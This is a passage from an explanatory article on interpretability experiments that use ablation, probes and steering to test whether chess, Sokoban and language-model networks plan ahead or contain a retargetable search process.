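They also ablated the single number in one attention head that controls how much information passes from the third move's landing square to the first move's. In more than 10% of puzzles, the effect was at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. Ablating the head's other 4,095 such numbers together had a much smaller effect. Other heads have attention patterns that follow the legal moves of a knight, a bishop or a rook. For example, in 60% of puzzles where the third move was a rook move, stopping the rook heads from carrying information out of its landing square had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. Doing the same to the heads for other pieces had little effect.

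These ablations are more informative than most because the researchers had a specific hypothesis about which connections should matter and tested others for comparison. But they show only that the network needs the information stored on a certain square, not what that information is. To find out, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a network's activity. It identified the third move correctly 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights. The probe alone would not have shown that the network uses this information.

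Jenner and colleagues tested whether the network looks ahead along one line of play, but not whether it compares several lines, which they would call search. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) reports that the network considers several sequences of moves and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this depends heavily on the position.

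A network can look ahead and still choose the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found the move that the network would choose at each layer by ablating everything after that layer. They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right move but the full network chose another. The tests for look-ahead gave similar results on these puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. The correct solution usually involved a sacrifice, and the late layers increasingly favoured safer play. When the researchers steered the network against this preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

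If the outcome score were the number of these puzzles solved, ablating the look-ahead would produce a deficit of 0, because the network already fails them all. Sandmann and colleagues could detect the look-ahead only because they measured the probability that the network still gave to the right move. The last layer contributed to many of these errors, but removing it lowered the network's chess rating in their tournament from 2,268 to 1,670.

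### Plans in a box-pushing game

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Several studies have examined one type of small network that learned the game from rewards, without a built-in model of its rules. The network has three layers and runs them three times before each move. If it has to wait six steps before its first move, its success rate rises by 4.7%, which suggests that it uses the time to plan.

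Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, required evidence that the network formed plans, evaluated them and acted on them before concluding that it was planning. They trained probes to read the direction in which the network would next push a box off each square. Together, these directions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the network had extra time. In some levels, the network seemed to try an obvious route, find it blocked and switch to a longer one.

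They then tried to change the plans. In levels where a box could take a short or a long route, they altered the network's activity by adding the probe's directions for the long route, and its direction for "never" along the short one. Doing this in the third layer made the network take the long route 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random changes of similar size. A similar intervention changed the player's own route 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8%. An ablation could have shown that the network needs this activity, but not that a different pattern of activity produces a different plan.

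A probe can also find information that has little influence on behaviour. In tests on difficult levels, Taufeeque and colleagues found that a probe for the next box the network would move scored 74 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy, but changing the activity this probe read had the intended effect on the next action only 5.5% of the time. The probe for the directions of the boxes scored 86, and changing the activity it read worked 49.3% of the time.

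Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, that they could read the plan without probes. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square of the board, and many channels represent movement in a particular direction. They classified 59 as path channels and ablated the values these carried over from the previous step. This cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while ablating the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. To allow for the different group sizes, they also ablated 37 random path channels, which cut it by 41.3%.

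The experiment is good evidence that the path channels store the plan. But the researchers erased only each channel's memory, so a channel that marks the targets could recover its information immediately from the current view of the board. Such a channel would look almost dispensable, even though the network needs the targets' locations to plan a route.

To find out how the network makes plans, Taufeeque and colleagues examined its weights. Some weights extend a route one square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a route and erases it. Other weights make competing directions suppress each other, so that only one route stays active. In a level with two equally good routes, the researchers ablated the connections between two directions, and both routes stayed active. This ablation was informative because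 they recorded its effect on the plan itself.

The 2024 paper concludes, with low confidence, that the network does not search, because the researchers found no sign that it assigns values to competing plans. The 2025 paper calls the network a mesa-optimizer and argues that activity in the path channels works somewhat like a value. The papers disagree partly about what counts as search. The network compares partial routes, but it tends to choose whichever connects to a target first instead of scoring complete plans.

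Even if this counts as search, it has no single location. The network applies the same weights at every square of the board, and Bush and colleagues could read the plan about equally well from all three layers.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. The first line of one couplet ended with "grab it", and the model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers examined the model's activity using learned features and found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. They found features for planned words like these in about half the poems they examined.

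When the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit", the model wrote towards "habit" instead, which also rhymes. A study that scored only whether couplets rhyme could therefore have found a deficit near 0 and missed the planning. To show that the features set the ending, the researchers also inserted other planned words. Across 25 poems, the model ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time, often changing the rest of the line to fit. In the example they tested at each position, the intervention worked only at the line break.

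Later studies of other models have had mixed results. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports similar planning circuits in other language models, and its simpler steering method could change the rhyme or the answer to a question in many of them. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, tested models of different sizes from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In all three, probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break, more clearly in larger models. But replacing the activity there with activity from another text showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on it.

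*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard, under which a model plans only if its representation of a future word helps to cause both that word and the earlier words that prepare for it. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" first has to write "an" instead of "a". Some models met this standard, because ablating the features for the planned word changed their output. In couplets, models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead.

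### Finding a fact and changing it

Locating a function might still be useful if it showed where to intervene. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, could reproduce.

They located each fact by causal tracing. For example, the model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" with 92% probability. Adding random noise to the name "Space Needle" reduces this to 0.1%. They then restore the original activity in a few neighbouring layers and measure how much of the probability returns. The recovered probability is close to a marginal contribution, since it is what those layers add when much of the other activity is damaged.

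They also edited the weights of one layer at a time to make the model give a false answer. If facts are easiest to change where the model stores them, edits should work best in the layers that causal tracing identifies. The correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for such edits, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

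The edits succeeded almost completely at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for causal tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found the same mismatch with other models, datasets, editing methods and measures of success. A layer can strongly affect whether the model recalls a fact and still not be the best place to change it. The same could be true of a network's goals, so a researcher who found a part that search depends on would still have to test whether changing it redirects the search.

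### One search module or many heuristics

*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, a 2022 post by John Wentworth, proposes redirecting the search in this way. The proposal assumes that an AI contains a general search process whose target can be changed, and an internal concept of what people want it to pursue. Developers would find both and make that concept the target of the search. Ablation might help them find the search process, but they would also need a way to change its target, like the thermostat's dial.

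Commenters on the post doubted that networks would be organised like this. One argued that search is slow compared with heuristics, or learned rules of thumb. Even if a network compares ten plans and chooses the best, most of its ability may come from how it generates those ten. Another gave the example of the chess engine Stockfish, which combines search with rules for judging whether a move is likely to win. If someone changed its goal to keeping as many pawns as possible, those rules would no longer help it find good moves.

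Wentworth replied that a system can generate heuristics for new goals. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to the exit, ignoring walls, is a useful guide wherever the exit is. People can also take on very different tasks, from finding housing at short notice to organising online events. Wentworth regards this as evidence that the human mind contains a search process with a changeable target. The commenter who had called search slow accepted that such a design is plausible, but still expected networks to be tuned mostly to their training tasks, with search playing a smaller part.

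Search can also happen partly outside the network. In the full Leela engine, the network suggests promising moves and evaluates positions, while a tree search explores continuations and selects the move. Ablating the network could ruin the engine's play, but it could never locate the tree search, which runs outside the network. A commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out that people often build tools for a task instead of doing all the work in their heads, and expected advanced AI systems to do the same.

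Each view predicts different experimental results:

| Experiment | One search module with a changeable target | Many specialised heuristics | Search partly outside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate one suspected part | Planning fails on many tasks, but simple reactions survive | Different parts affect different tasks | The network guides the outside search less well |
| Give the part a new goal | The system pursues the new goal skilfully, even around new obstacles | The system pursues it badly unless many parts change | The outside search must receive the new goal too |
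| Move the part to another system | It helps with planning there once it has suitable inputs | It helps only with tasks like the original one | Moving the outside program transfers part of the planning ability |
| Remove outside tools | Planning hardly changes | Planning hardly changes | Planning gets much worse |

Ablation is the weakest of these tests. Self-repair can hide the loss of a search module, and planning can fail on many tasks after the removal of a part that supports search without performing it, as a power supply would. Changing the goal is more informative because altering a power supply could not make the system pursue a new target.

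Few experiments have gone that far. Taufeeque and colleagues came close to moving a part in 2024, when they removed the Sokoban network's final output stage and used probes to read its moves from the remaining layers. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it could then solve some larger puzzles, including a 13-by-17 one. This shows that the planning layers do not depend on the original output stage or board size, although the goal of the game was the same.

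*Searching for Goals* tested the idea of a changeable target more directly, using a small agent in a simple open-ended game world. The researchers looked for information about the agent's goals and changed it. They could at least partly redirect reflexes that depended on the current goal, but found no long-term reasoning that they could redirect to a new goal. This fits the view that the agent relies on specialised heuristics, though an agent this small may have had little use for general search.
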